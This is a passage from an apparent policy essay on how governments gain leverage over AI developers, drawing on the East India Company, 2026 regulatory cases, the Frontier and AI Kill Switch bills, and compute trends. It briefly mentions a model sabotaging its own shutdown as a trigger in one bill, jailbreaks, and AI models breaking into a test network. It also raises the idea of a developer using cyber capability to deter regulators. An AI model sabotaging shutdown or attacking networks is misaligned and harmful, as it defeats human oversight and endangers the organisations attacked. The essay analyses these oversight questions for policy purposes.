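When news of the diwani reached London in 1766, shareholders demanded higher dividends and ministers wanted a share of the revenue. Lord Chatham, who led the government, argued that Bengal legally belonged to the Crown. The Company replied that it held the revenues by a grant from the Mughal emperor, so Britain had no claim to them. *The British Enlightenment and Ideas of Empire in India 1756-1773*, a 2005 dissertation, records that the government failed to establish its right.

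In 1767 the Company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year, between 10% and 20% of the expected revenue, and Parliament limited the Company's dividend. The settlement left the ownership of Bengal unresolved. Like the Trump administration's 25% share of Nvidia's H200 sales, the payment gave the government a financial interest in an activity it might later need to restrain.

The navy's help didn't give the government much control over the Company either. In 1769 the Crown asked for its naval commander to have a vote on the Company's governing councils in India. The directors agreed only to let him take part in decisions about war and peace when the king's forces were involved.

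### The rescue of 1773

Famine struck Bengal soon afterwards. *British India*, an online history, estimates that a sixth of the population died, while Warren Hastings, who became the Company's governor there in 1772, put the deaths at a third. The Company kept collecting the land tax, but its revenue still fell by £400,000, as much as it paid the state each year, and its military costs rose by over £160,000. In the summer of 1772, a banking crisis spread from London across Europe, and the Company could not sell its goods quickly enough to pay its debts. When the Bank of England refused to lend it more, the Company had to ask the government for a loan.

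This gave the prime minister, Lord North, an advantage that Chatham had lacked. In 1767, ministers would have had to defeat the Company in Parliament or in court to take Bengal's revenues. Now the Company needed money from the government soon, because its bills were falling due, so North could attach terms to the money and wait for the Company to accept them.

He lent the Company £1.4 million, suspended the annual payment and capped the dividend at 6% until the loan was repaid. Parliament accompanied the loan with the *Regulating Act* of 1773, stating in the preamble that the Company's charters lacked "sufficient force and efficacy to prevent various abuses". The Act created a governor-general and council for Bengal, and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence on revenue, war and diplomacy.

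The directors fought these terms. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022) draws on the records of 16,740 Company meetings between 1678 and 1795. The directors called the power to appoint their officials in India an "undoubted legal right" and said they would rather refuse the loan than accept Parliament's conditions. That threat had some force, because the Company's bankruptcy would have reduced customs revenue and hurt its many creditors. The Company also had friends in the House of Commons, where many members held its stock. North dropped the question of who owned Bengal and left the Company's monopoly in place.

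In terms of the earlier model, F and S were both high, because the Company faced ruin without the loan and its ruin would have badly hurt the state. North therefore got supervision of the Company but not control. The rescue also hurt Britain because it included the Tea Act, which helped the Company sell its surplus tea in America and provoked the Boston Tea Party.

Srivastava argues that Parliament also intervened because the state could not tolerate the Company's claim to sovereignty in its own right. On this account, wars and peace negotiations had led the directors to think of sovereignty as something the Company possessed, no longer as something the Crown had lent it. In 1698 the directors had defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances", but in 1772 they spoke only of rights. The change in language is striking, but money explains the timing of the intervention better. Ministers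 acted in 1767, when the Company seemed rich, and in 1773, when it was nearly bankrupt.

### Fox's defeat and Pitt's success

North's supervision soon failed. Hastings became the first governor-general, but three of his four councillors, who had come from England, outvoted him for two years. In 1782 the House of Commons called on the directors to remove him. They agreed in August but reversed the decision in October, saying he was too useful to lose during a war.

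The next year the Company needed financial help again, and Charles James Fox, a minister in the new coalition government, tried to take it over. His India Bill would have given its powers for four years to seven commissioners named in the Bill. Nobody could dismiss them without a formal request from either House of Parliament. The directors protested that Fox was seizing their property, and other chartered bodies feared for their own rights. Opponents also accused Fox of wanting to give the Company's jobs to his supporters. The Bill passed the Commons easily, but George III let it be known that he would regard any lord who voted for it as an enemy. The Lords rejected it by 95 votes to 76, and the king dismissed the government.

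William Pitt, the new prime minister, asked the Company for less than Fox had and consulted the directors first. His India Act of 1784 set up a six-member Board of Control to direct the Company's political, military and revenue policy. The directors kept control of trade and most appointments. In the same year Parliament cut the duty on tea from over 100% to 12.5%, which undercut smugglers and raised the Company's sales. Pitt had lowered c, what the Company stood to lose by obeying, and he got most of the political control that Fox had wanted.

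He also strengthened that control in 1788. The directors had refused to pay for four royal regiments he was sending to India, so he passed another Act confirming that the Board could make them pay.

Controlling the directors did not give the government control over events in India. The voyage took about five months each way, so a governor could start a war and end it before London replied. Pitt's Act forbade "schemes of conquest and extension of dominion", and Bowen finds that those in London consistently opposed taking more territory. But governors-general conquered much of India over the next four decades.

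Parliament also tried to punish an individual. The Commons impeached Hastings over his conduct in India, and the House of Lords tried him from 1788 to 1795 and acquitted him. The trial publicised the Company's abuses and established that its officials might have to answer to Parliament, but it came too late to change anything Hastings had done.

### Charters that ran out

The Company's privileges lasted for a fixed term, and Parliament used each renewal to take something away.

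| Renewal | What the Company lost | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1793 | A small part of its trade, because it had to carry 3,000 tons of goods a year for private merchants | Its monopoly and territory for 20 years |
| 1813 | The monopoly of trade with India | The China and tea trade, and its territory, for 20 years |
| 1833 | The China monopoly and all its remaining commercial business | The government of India for 20 years, and a guaranteed dividend |
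| 1853 | Its control of civil service appointments, and a third of the directors' seats, which went to Crown nominees | The government of India, until Parliament decided otherwise |

A fixed term changes who has to get a law passed. Fox needed majorities in both Houses to take the Company's powers, so its supporters had to defeat him in only one. When its term was running out, the Company needed majorities in both Houses to keep those powers, and its opponents could win by blocking a new Act. The state could then carry out its threat by doing nothing, as with Nvidia's export licences.

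Under the *East India Company Act 1793*, the monopoly would end only if Parliament gave three years' notice. Giving notice was easy because members did not have to agree on what should replace the Company, and after that the Company was the side that needed a new law. The Act also made the Company fund its own supervisors by paying the Board of Control's salaries and expenses, up to £16,000 a year.

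The known renewal date also helped the Company's rivals. Merchants in Liverpool, Glasgow and other towns knew when to organise and petitioned in large numbers before the 1813 renewal. By then the Company was short of money again and had borrowed £2.5 million from the government in 1812.

Parliament first ended the Company's trade monopolies, the part of its role that others could most easily take over. Many British merchants were ready to trade with India in 1813 and with China in 1833, so the state would lose little by opening the trade to them. No one else was ready to govern India, so a threat to let the Company's government lapse would have been much less credible, and Parliament renewed it each time. In 1813 Parliament did settle the old argument over who owned the Company's territories by declaring the Crown sovereign over them, forty years after North had avoided the question.

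The Company's own leverage was shrinking. According to Bowen, Britain's stock market and system of public borrowing outgrew the Company, so by the 1820s it had lost its old importance in the City of London. The government had many other lenders and therefore less reason to protect the Company. Adam Smith's followers had also made monopolies unpopular.

Parliament bought the shareholders' consent to the losses with compensation. From 1834 they received a fixed 10.5% a year on £6 million of stock, or £630,000, which came from taxes on Indians, who had no vote. Travers suggests in *Era of gentlemanly capitalism secured jewel in the crown* that the shareholders had in effect become "holders of imperial annuities" and the directors consultants to the state.

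Parliament made its greatest gains in political control over the Company in 1773, 1784 and 1858, when the charter was not due for renewal. Bankruptcy, misgovernment in India and rebellion prompted those changes. The renewals did most to open up trade. Seeley noticed in *The expansion of England* that the Company changed at exact twenty-year intervals from 1773, a pattern that can make the expiry dates look more important than they were.

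### An army that could not protect its owner

Clive told Parliament in 1769 that the Company had 50,000 soldiers, about as many as Britain's peacetime army. Srivastava writes that by 1800 its forces were larger than England's. Its forces in 1805 are commonly estimated at about 155,000, roughly the size of Britain's regular army during the war with Napoleon.

This army protected the Company from Indian rulers and gave it some influence in London. Francis Baring, a director, wrote in 1797 that once it surrendered the sword, "there was an end to the Company as sovereigns". But the directors could not have used the army against Parliament. Most of the soldiers were Indian, but their officers were British, had families and property in Britain, and would have been committing treason. Replacement officers and much of the army's equipment came by sea, on routes that the Royal Navy controlled.

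In 1857 most of the Indian regiments in the Company's Bengal army mutinied, and a wider rebellion followed. Britain sent royal troops to help put it down. The Company petitioned to keep its role, but Parliament passed the Government of India Act in August 1858, and the Crown took over the territory and the army that November. The takeover was fairly easy because ministers had directed policy through the Board of Control for over seventy years and could keep the Company's officials in their posts.

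### What the case shows about lasting leverage

The British state gained leverage over the Company even as the Company gained land and soldiers. By 1833 the Company ruled 93.7 million people, who paid £22.7 million a year in tax, yet it was less able to resist Parliament than it had been in 1767. This counts against the idea that a firm escapes its home state's control once it is large enough. Size mattered less than the fact that the Company never found a substitute for British law, officers and sea power, while the state found other merchants and lenders.

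The case is less encouraging about how states use leverage. Parliament acted quickly when its revenue or British creditors were at risk, but it did little to stop the taxation and wars that harmed Indians. It had told the Company not to expand its empire, but kept that empire after gaining control of it.

Parliament also had luck and time that another state may not have. If Bengal had produced the surplus that Clive promised, the Company might never have needed a rescue, and could have offered loans in exchange for easier terms. The Company's power grew over decades, so Parliament could make a mistake in 1773 and correct it in 1784. Advanced AI could change much more between one law and the next. The Company also relied on British officers who could refuse its orders, and an AI firm might depend less on such people.

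## When a regulator's threat is believed

The seven cases differ widely in how long the state took to act, what it wanted and what it had to give up. Parliament needed ninety-one years to take over the East India Company, while the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market in a day.

| Case | Demand | Input used | Cost to the firm | Cost to the state | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
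| Commerce Department and Anthropic | A fix for a jailbreak, closer cooperation | Export licence | Two new models offline for about 18 days | Two weeks without Mythos 5 for many American defenders, resentful allies | Under 3 weeks | Anthropic complied |
| Pentagon and Anthropic | An end to two limits on military use | Defence contracts | An agreement worth up to $200 million, some other customers | Replacing a model in classified systems | Over 9 months so far | Anthropic refused |
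| Washington and Nvidia | A share of revenue, conditions on Chinese sales | Export licences | A $4.5 billion charge, later 25% of licensed sales | A weaker ban on chips it thought dangerous | 4 months to the first deal | Nvidia agreed to pay |
| State and local regulators and xAI | Air permits for gas turbines, which officials hardly pressed for | Air permits | No fine so far | None yet, though Mississippi feared losing investment | Over 2 years so far | Officials gave way, and the NAACP's lawsuit continues |
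| European Commission and X | Changes to checkmarks, advertising records and data access | Market access, through fines | €120 million | American trade threats and visa bans | 31 months | X promised changes |
| China and Ant Group | Bank-like regulation, less control for Jack Ma | Stock market listing, property rights | A $35 billion share sale, three-quarters of its value | Some investor confidence, hard to measure | Under 3 years | Ant complied |
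| Parliament and the East India Company | Money, then supervision, then control | Monopoly, loans | Its trade, then its territory | Customs revenue and creditors at risk in each crisis | 91 years | The Crown took over |

The state usually got its way when it could withhold something without interrupting a service that many people relied on. Fable 5 was three days old when Lutnick restricted it, Ant's shares had not begun trading, and Nvidia's chips had not reached their Chinese buyers. The rescue of the East India Company in 1773 is a partial exception, because the company's bankruptcy would have hurt the state too.

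Officials also did better when they only had to refuse permission. An exporter without a licence cannot legally ship anything, but in Southaven somebody would have had to order xAI to switch off turbines that were already running.

The state's demand mattered at least as much as its threat. Lutnick and the European Commission asked for changes that were fairly easy to make. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with much larger losses than Lutnick threatened, but it still failed because it wanted a concession the company was determined not to make. When a company gives in to a small demand, the state can therefore look more powerful than it is.

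The cases give mixed evidence on whether courts weaken a government's threat. Judge Lin's injunction greatly weakened the Pentagon's, and Beijing subdued Ant partly because no court stood in the way. But Parliament worked through statutes, compensated the shareholders and ended up with more control than Beijing has sought over Ant. The June order had a doubtful legal basis but still worked because it ended before any judge ruled.

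States that rely on a firm don't all treat it the same way. Beijing tightened its hold on DeepSeek's staff partly because it needed the company, while Mississippi and the Justice Department protected xAI because they wanted its investment and its model. The difference depends partly on the means available. Beijing can take engineers' passports without stopping their work, but shutting off xAI's turbines may stop its data centre from running.

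The seven cases were chosen because something happened, so they are a poor guide to how often threats work. A threat that a firm believes may leave little trace, because nobody has to carry it out. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 after a request, and other companies may have changed their plans without telling anyone.

### Why a smaller penalty can work better

In the earlier model, a firm obeys if qF is greater than c, its cost of obeying, and the state acts only if R is greater than S. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that c = 2 and a government can choose among three penalties.

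| Penalty | Firm's loss (F) | State's loss (S) | State's gain (R) | Firm's estimate that the state will act (q) | Expected loss (qF) | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small fine | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.48 | Refuses and pays |
| Pausing one product | 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 3.2 | Obeys |
| Disconnecting the whole firm | 30 | 15 | 3 | 0.05 | 1.5 | Refuses |

The firm believes the state would fine it, but it can afford the fine. It doubts the state would disconnect it, because the state would lose 15 to gain 3. Threatening to pause one product works because the pause would hurt the firm eight times as much as it would hurt the state. A government that wants more leverage should look for penalties with a high ratio of harm to the firm (F) to harm to the state (S).

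Small penalties can also add up. If obeying cost the firm 6, the threat of a single month's pause would not be enough to make it obey, since the expected loss is 3.2. But the government could renew the pause. If its own gain and loss stay the same, it has as much reason to act in the second month as in the first, and over two months the firm expects to lose 6.4. Over a year of pauses the firm would lose 48, more than from disconnection, and the government would not lose more than it gained in any month.

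Schelling's 1956 essay gave a further reason for dividing a threat into parts. Carrying out the first small part shows that the rest will follow, and the threatening side has an extra motive to carry it out because doing so teaches the other side a lesson. In the model, q for the next penalty rises each time the government imposes one and falls each time it backs down.

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite built a theory of regulation on similar reasoning in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. Most of it happens at the base, where inspectors try to persuade firms to comply. If a firm resists, they move up to warning letters, fines, criminal charges, suspension of its licence and, at the top, permanent loss of the licence. They move back down when the firm cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted the top sanction to be severe,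 because firms are easier to persuade when they know what could follow. But they thought that a regulator with only the most drastic sanction would seldom dare to use it, and that firms would know this.

The United States has lacked the middle steps of this pyramid in its control of frontier models. In June officials went from talks to a worldwide licence requirement within days. The Pentagon went from negotiation to a three-day ultimatum, and then to a designation meant for security threats. The European Union's AI Office has escalating powers that are closer to the theory.

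Gradual escalation gives a firm time to expand the disputed activity, as xAI did when it brought in 32 more turbines after the NAACP sued. The legal scholars Robert Baldwin and Julia Black also point out that a regulator facing a possible catastrophe may have to go straight to the top of the pyramid. For example, an official who believed that a model was about to help someone release a pathogen could not begin with a warning letter.

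### The enforcers and the levers

American states have passed the main laws on frontier AI safety. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and allows penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

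| Maximum penalty | Time OpenAI needed to earn it in 2025 (revenue about $13 billion) | Time Alphabet needed to earn it in 2025 (revenue just over $400 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53, or a first violation of RAISE) | 40 minutes | 80 seconds |
| $3 million (a later violation of RAISE) | 2 hours | 4 minutes |

These fines may be enough to make developers comply with much of what the laws require. Publishing a document or reporting an incident costs a developer little, and a lawsuit by a state attorney general brings bad publicity on top of the fine. But the fines are far too small to deter a company that would gain hundreds of millions of dollars by releasing a model before finishing its safety tests. Neither law lets the attorney general license models or order one off the market.

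Other bodies hold the strong levers. The Bureau of Industry and Security controls export licences, utilities and grid operators decide on power connections, and the defence secretary and the Pentagon's contracting officers control defence contracts. None of them has to help if California's attorney general catches a developer ignoring its own safety framework.

The bodies that control chips, power and government contracts may not want to help a safety regulator. The export bureau's main concern in licensing chips is China, and utilities want large customers. The Pentagon used its contracts to press Anthropic to drop restrictions, the opposite of what a safety regulator would usually demand. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government, is in the same department as the export bureau but cannot refuse anyone a licence.

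### Permissions that expire and permits with conditions

A safety regulator would have more leverage if developers needed a permit that expired unless the regulator renewed it. Parliament had this advantage over the East India Company, which needed a new Act every twenty years to keep its privileges. A developer in the same position would have to show that its model was safe enough, and the regulator could enforce that requirement by refusing to renew the permit.

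American law weakens the threat of an expiring licence. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal licence for a continuing activity stays valid while the agency considers a timely application to renew it. Indian Point 2, a nuclear reactor near New York City, ran for five years after its original licence expired in 2013 because regulators had not finished their review. Congress would have to write an exception for AI if it wanted a model to stop running when its licence expired with a renewal still under review.

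Setting an expiry date on a model's permission also doesn't reduce the harm of switching off a model that hospitals and ministries use. Officials who fear that harm will renew the permission whatever the developer has done. They would have more freedom when deciding whether to permit each new model, as Lutnick did with Fable 5.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine the law on requiring government approval, which could apply to training a model, publishing its weights and offering access online. One precedent they use is the Food and Drug Administration, which checks a drug at several stages before anyone can sell it. They conclude that an agency would need new authority from Congress. They expect courts to treat a ban on releasing a model as a prior restraint, a limit on speech before it happens, but to allow it if developers get proper procedural protection. They are more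 worried that agencies may write rules too slowly to keep up with AI.

A government could instead attach safety conditions to permits that AI developers need anyway. This works best where the government is an owner or a buyer, because it can negotiate terms, as the Department of Energy can when it leases sites for data centres. An air regulator has much less freedom, since its statute normally lets it set conditions on air pollution but not on how a company tests its models. The permit holder may also not be the AI developer, because Oracle or a property developer often runs the building.

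Tax breaks avoid one of these problems. If Texas made its tax exemption for data centres depend on obeying a safety rule, carrying out the threat to withdraw it would save the state money, so S would be close to zero or even negative. The state would still risk losing the next data centre to Oklahoma.

### The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

Two bills introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 would give federal officials direct power over models. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which grew out of a broader draft that he and Democrat Lori Trahan had released earlier in the summer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with the state laws. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Politico's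 *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the bill came days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had been involved in a serious cyber incident.

| | Frontier Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Ground for an order | A model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | An incident has occurred, such as a model sabotaging its own shutdown or causing at least 10 deaths |
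| Duration | 45 days at first, then 90 days at a time | No limit in the bill |
| Challenge | Hearing at Commerce, then a federal court in Washington once the order is final | Request for reconsideration within 48 hours, then the D.C. Circuit |
| Maximum civil penalty for defying an order | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

These penalties are far heavier than the states' fines. At its 2025 rate of revenue, OpenAI would lose more than a quarter of its income by defying a Frontier Act order and more than half by defying the other kind of order. Wilfully defying a Frontier Act order could also bring up to ten years in prison.

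The Frontier Act would require developers to report on their models and undergo audits, with stricter duties for bigger spenders. Companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of recent spending on AI would have to hire a licensed outside verifier. Failing to meet these duties could cost $1 million per violation per day. Large developers would also need a disclosure statement, renewed every year, to operate a frontier model. The statement is a registration form, although the yearly renewal makes it resemble a permit that expires. The fine for not having one would be only $10,000 a day.

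To restrict a model, the secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The secretary could restrict one use or one group of users rather than the whole model. To renew a 90-day order, the secretary would have to make a new finding based on the facts at that time. This protects the developer, because the order expires if the government does nothing.

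An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Congress moves at tech pace*, objects that the bill would let officials see a great deal but act only on large events. This leaves a section missing from the pyramid. If a verifier found a company's safeguards inadequate but the danger was not imminent, the government could publicise the finding and fine the company for breaking its own framework, but could not pause the product.

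The AI Kill Switch Act has a wider range of measures. It would require developers earning at least $500 million a year from the technology to be able to suspend individual accounts, cut off users' access or shut a model down. It also directs the department to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. Having a backup or earlier version would make the threat of an order much easier to believe, because a hospital that can switch to last year's model loses little when this year's goes offline. But officials could act only after an incident, and the bill excludes structured testing. That might leave out the summer's break-ins, which happened during tests, although the government could argue that a test that reaches real companies is not a controlled one.

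Neither bill has become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists that bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was no consensus in Congress and that the president still opposed regulation. Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) reported that Kennedy was about to introduce his own kill switch bill, but that senators did not expect any of the AI proposals to move soon. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

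### The same powers in the hands of an abusive government

The most serious objection to all these designs is that an official with the power to stop a dangerous model could also use it against a critic's model. Lin found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its public statements. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that another administration might have done what Trump's did in June. But it fears that officials could give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the Democrats, or delay one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested.

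Large companies may mind government by discretion less than one would expect. Just Security argues that firms with good access to the White House can gain more from informal deals than from a general law, while smaller competitors struggle to learn the rules. A government that rules this way would then get companies that are friendly but not necessarily safe.

Arbitrary use also weakens later threats that are lawful and justified. Let p be the probability, in the firm's view, that the government will punish it even if it obeys. Obeying now costs c + pF, so the firm obeys only if:

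(q − p)F > c

The pause that worked earlier had c = 2, F = 4 and q = 0.8. If p is zero, the left side is 3.2 and the firm obeys. If officials have punished enough obedient firms to raise p to 0.4, the left side falls to 1.6 and the firm refuses, even though the government is just as likely to punish refusal. Selling exemptions also weakens the threat by lowering q, since a firm that expects to buy its way out has less reason to fear the penalty.

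Defenders of these powers reply that a clear statute and review by judges would keep p low. The Frontier Act would require written reasons, stated conditions for lifting an order, publication of final orders and notice to Congress. It would also make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would be considerably better than a private letter with no explanation.

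An official could still avoid this protective procedure by giving a different reason, such as the risk of a foreign army using the model. The June order might have avoided it this way, because a jailbreak that exposed minor software flaws was unlikely to endanger fifty lives.

Court review could also come too late. A developer ordinarily could not challenge a provisional order in court until the secretary had made it final, so a shutdown as short as Anthropic's could begin and end without ordinary court review. The bill allows claims that the law itself is unconstitutional, but this exception doesn't clearly cover a claim that a particular order was revenge. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could go to court sooner but would have to obey the order in the meantime unless the court suspended it. The D.C. Circuit's ruling on the Pentagon's designation suggests that some judges would defer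 heavily to officials who invoked national security.

Judicial review offers even less protection against favouritism. A court can cancel an unlawful order, but in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the Supreme Court held that judges should generally not review an agency's decision not to punish a violation. The Clean Air Act let the NAACP sue xAI when officials would not, but neither AI bill gives private groups a similar right to sue developers. The Frontier Act would let state attorneys general sue over the reporting and verification duties, but it would pause their case if the federal attorney general sued over the same violations. It would also block new state rules on the subjects that SB 53 and RAISE cover. Only the federal government could restrict a model under the emergency power, so the power would be little threat to a company with allies in that government.

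## Whether the leverage lasts as AI becomes more capable

The Frontier Act's powers would be suited to the AI companies of 2026, which run their models in large, visible data centres and sell access to them under American law. More capable AI could reduce what a company needs from the state, so the powers would hurt it less. It could also increase what the state needs from the company, making officials less willing to use the powers. These changes could happen at very different speeds.

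### Electricity and chips

So far, progress in AI has made developers want more electricity. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold each year between 2010 and 2024. Algorithms became more efficient over the same period, but developers used the gains to train larger models and keep up with their rivals.

Matching a given level of ability, however, takes less hardware every year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute required falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt the most advanced AI development. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia sells. If a model needs 100,000 today and the trend continues, this is how many GPUs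 an equally capable one would need:

| Years from now | If the need falls 3 times a year | If it falls 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33,000 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 28 |
| 3 | 3,700 | Less than one |
| 5 | 400 | Less than one |

At the slower rate, a single chip would be enough after about ten and a half years. Either rate could change before then, but the gap between them means a government relying on control of chips can't know how much time it has.

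Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett notes that a few GPUs are enough, and that the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte. An Nvidia server with eight B200 chips can hold them in memory and draws about 14 kilowatts, which a large home generator can supply. A regulator who disconnects a gigawatt data centre therefore can't be sure that nobody is running the model elsewhere. No one has found a way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy, either.

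Falling hardware needs matter more for thieves and fugitives than for a company with millions of customers. One server can answer only a small number of people at once, while a gigawatt site has room for tens of thousands of servers. A company earns its income, and does much of its research, by running many copies of its models. Falling hardware needs therefore make it harder for a government to keep a dangerous ability out of everyone's hands, but they do much less to help a large company defy its regulator and stay in business.

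An AI company could try to supply its own hardware. Some developers already generate their own power, but making chips is much harder. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2020 and began volume production there only in late 2024, even though it already had more than thirty years of experience, finished designs and access to ASML's machines. Better AI might shorten the design work, but an AI company would still have to buy the machines and wait for the factory to be built.

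Robots might eventually do the building. But they need chips and motors too, and China makes about 90% of the rare-earth magnets used in those motors. A company that started with a million capable robots and doubled the number every year would take ten years to reach a billion. Throughout that time, it would be building factories and moving materials on land that some government controls.

### Permits and export licences

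A company that grows faster needs more permits. AI can find promising sites and prepare applications, which may save months, but an official or a town council still has to approve the applications. A developer could avoid these permits only if it stopped expanding on land, and even an orbital data centre would need federal licences.

Export licences may matter more as models improve, because governments have more reason to control a model that can break into networks or help design weapons. The Commerce Department required licences for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of what they could do, but not for Anthropic's weaker models. However, a developer could become less dependent on export licences by using its best model itself instead of selling access to it. For example, it could use the model to design medicines and then export those.

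### Wealth that exists in law

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. It ended the first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The share price on 4 December implied a value of around $2.2 trillion, based on *Fortune*'s figures.

Almost all of this wealth consists of legal claims, like Jack Ma's stake in Ant. If courts stopped recognising those claims, Anthropic's shareholders would have next to nothing, even though the company would still have its staff and model weights.

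AI companies therefore depend more on property law as they succeed, and for now F, what a firm would lose if the state acted against it, is rising. S, the state's own loss, also rises once pension funds and small investors own part of the company. Anthropic's lawsuits showed why an American government can't easily threaten property.

More capable AI would end a company's dependence on property law only if the company could keep its possessions without the law's help. The East India Company could do this in Bengal, where it had an army, but never in London. A company with its own robots and weapons might also be able to, but not one whose main asset is its share price.

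Courts are harder to replace with AI than lawyers are. If AI made legal work almost free, an AI company could contest every order it received, and an understaffed regulator might have to buy AI from that same company to answer in time. But the company would still need a judge to rule in its favor and officials to obey the ruling.

### Protection against theft and attack

Companies can hire guards and security engineers, but they have no spies and cannot arrest people or punish a foreign government. In March 2025 Anthropic asked the White House for classified channels between AI developers and intelligence agencies, faster security clearances for the industry's staff, and new security standards for AI infrastructure.

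The government has accepted much of this role. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told national-security agencies to "develop partnerships with willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI from foreign theft, according to the America First Policy Institute. In December the National Security Agency (NSA) announced that it was working with AI developers because foreign intelligence services were "actively targeting" them (Lotz 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*).

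The developers have good reason to want help. The research organisation RAND grades the protection of AI models from level 1 to 5. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at about level 3, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not a well-resourced state. A forum post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, puts most of them at level 2 or 3. It estimates that reaching level 5, the standard needed against the most capable states, could take five years of research and a huge investment.

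Rivals can also use distillation to copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In September 2026 three American agencies warned that six Chinese firms had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A developer can block suspicious accounts, but only a government can impose the escalating legal penalties that Just Security proposes.

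Firms badly need this protection, but it gives a regulator little leverage. Officials could withhold warnings and clearances from one company more easily than they could withhold police protection, but if a foreign agency then stole the company's model, the United States would suffer too. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the government must treat the security of these companies as its own responsibility rather than leave it to them as a business decision. A government that accepts this argument would find it hard to threaten to withdraw its protection.

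Protection may also give officials influence less directly, because agencies that help secure a company learn what it is building. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the NSA's efforts over AI and encryption to "a secret regulatory regime". A company that relies on an agency for warnings about foreign spies has some reason to listen when the agency asks it to slow down.

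#### What the December 2026 cyber tests suggest

Whether firms will keep needing this help depends partly on how well AI can attack and defend networks. On 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, published tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The institute had spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, without deliberately including a way to break in.

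| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These figures come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). All three models are OpenAI's. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, wrote that it had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the best result in April had been a break-in to a small, weakly defended network.

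The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The institute had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the public could not expect the same results.

A developer can use such a model to search its own network for weaknesses, for a few hundred dollars per search. Attackers can search the same network once they have a comparable model, and they may benefit sooner. Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but by September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.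 For the next few years, then, better AI will probably increase the companies' need for government protection.

The results are more worrying as evidence of what a developer could do to others. OpenAI decides who may use its model without safeguards, so it can attack networks in ways its customers can't. If it used that ability to deter a regulator, it would raise S, what the state stands to lose by acting. But its executives and offices are in the United States, where officials could arrest the people responsible, and the government has skilled hackers and access to other companies' models. The test was also run against a network that nobody was monitoring, so it is weak evidence that a company could win a fight with the government.

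### How much states need AI firms today

AI is useful to the American economy but not yet essential to most of it. About a quarter of businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures that *Fortune* reported in December 2026. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 16% of employees said they used it every day. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom.

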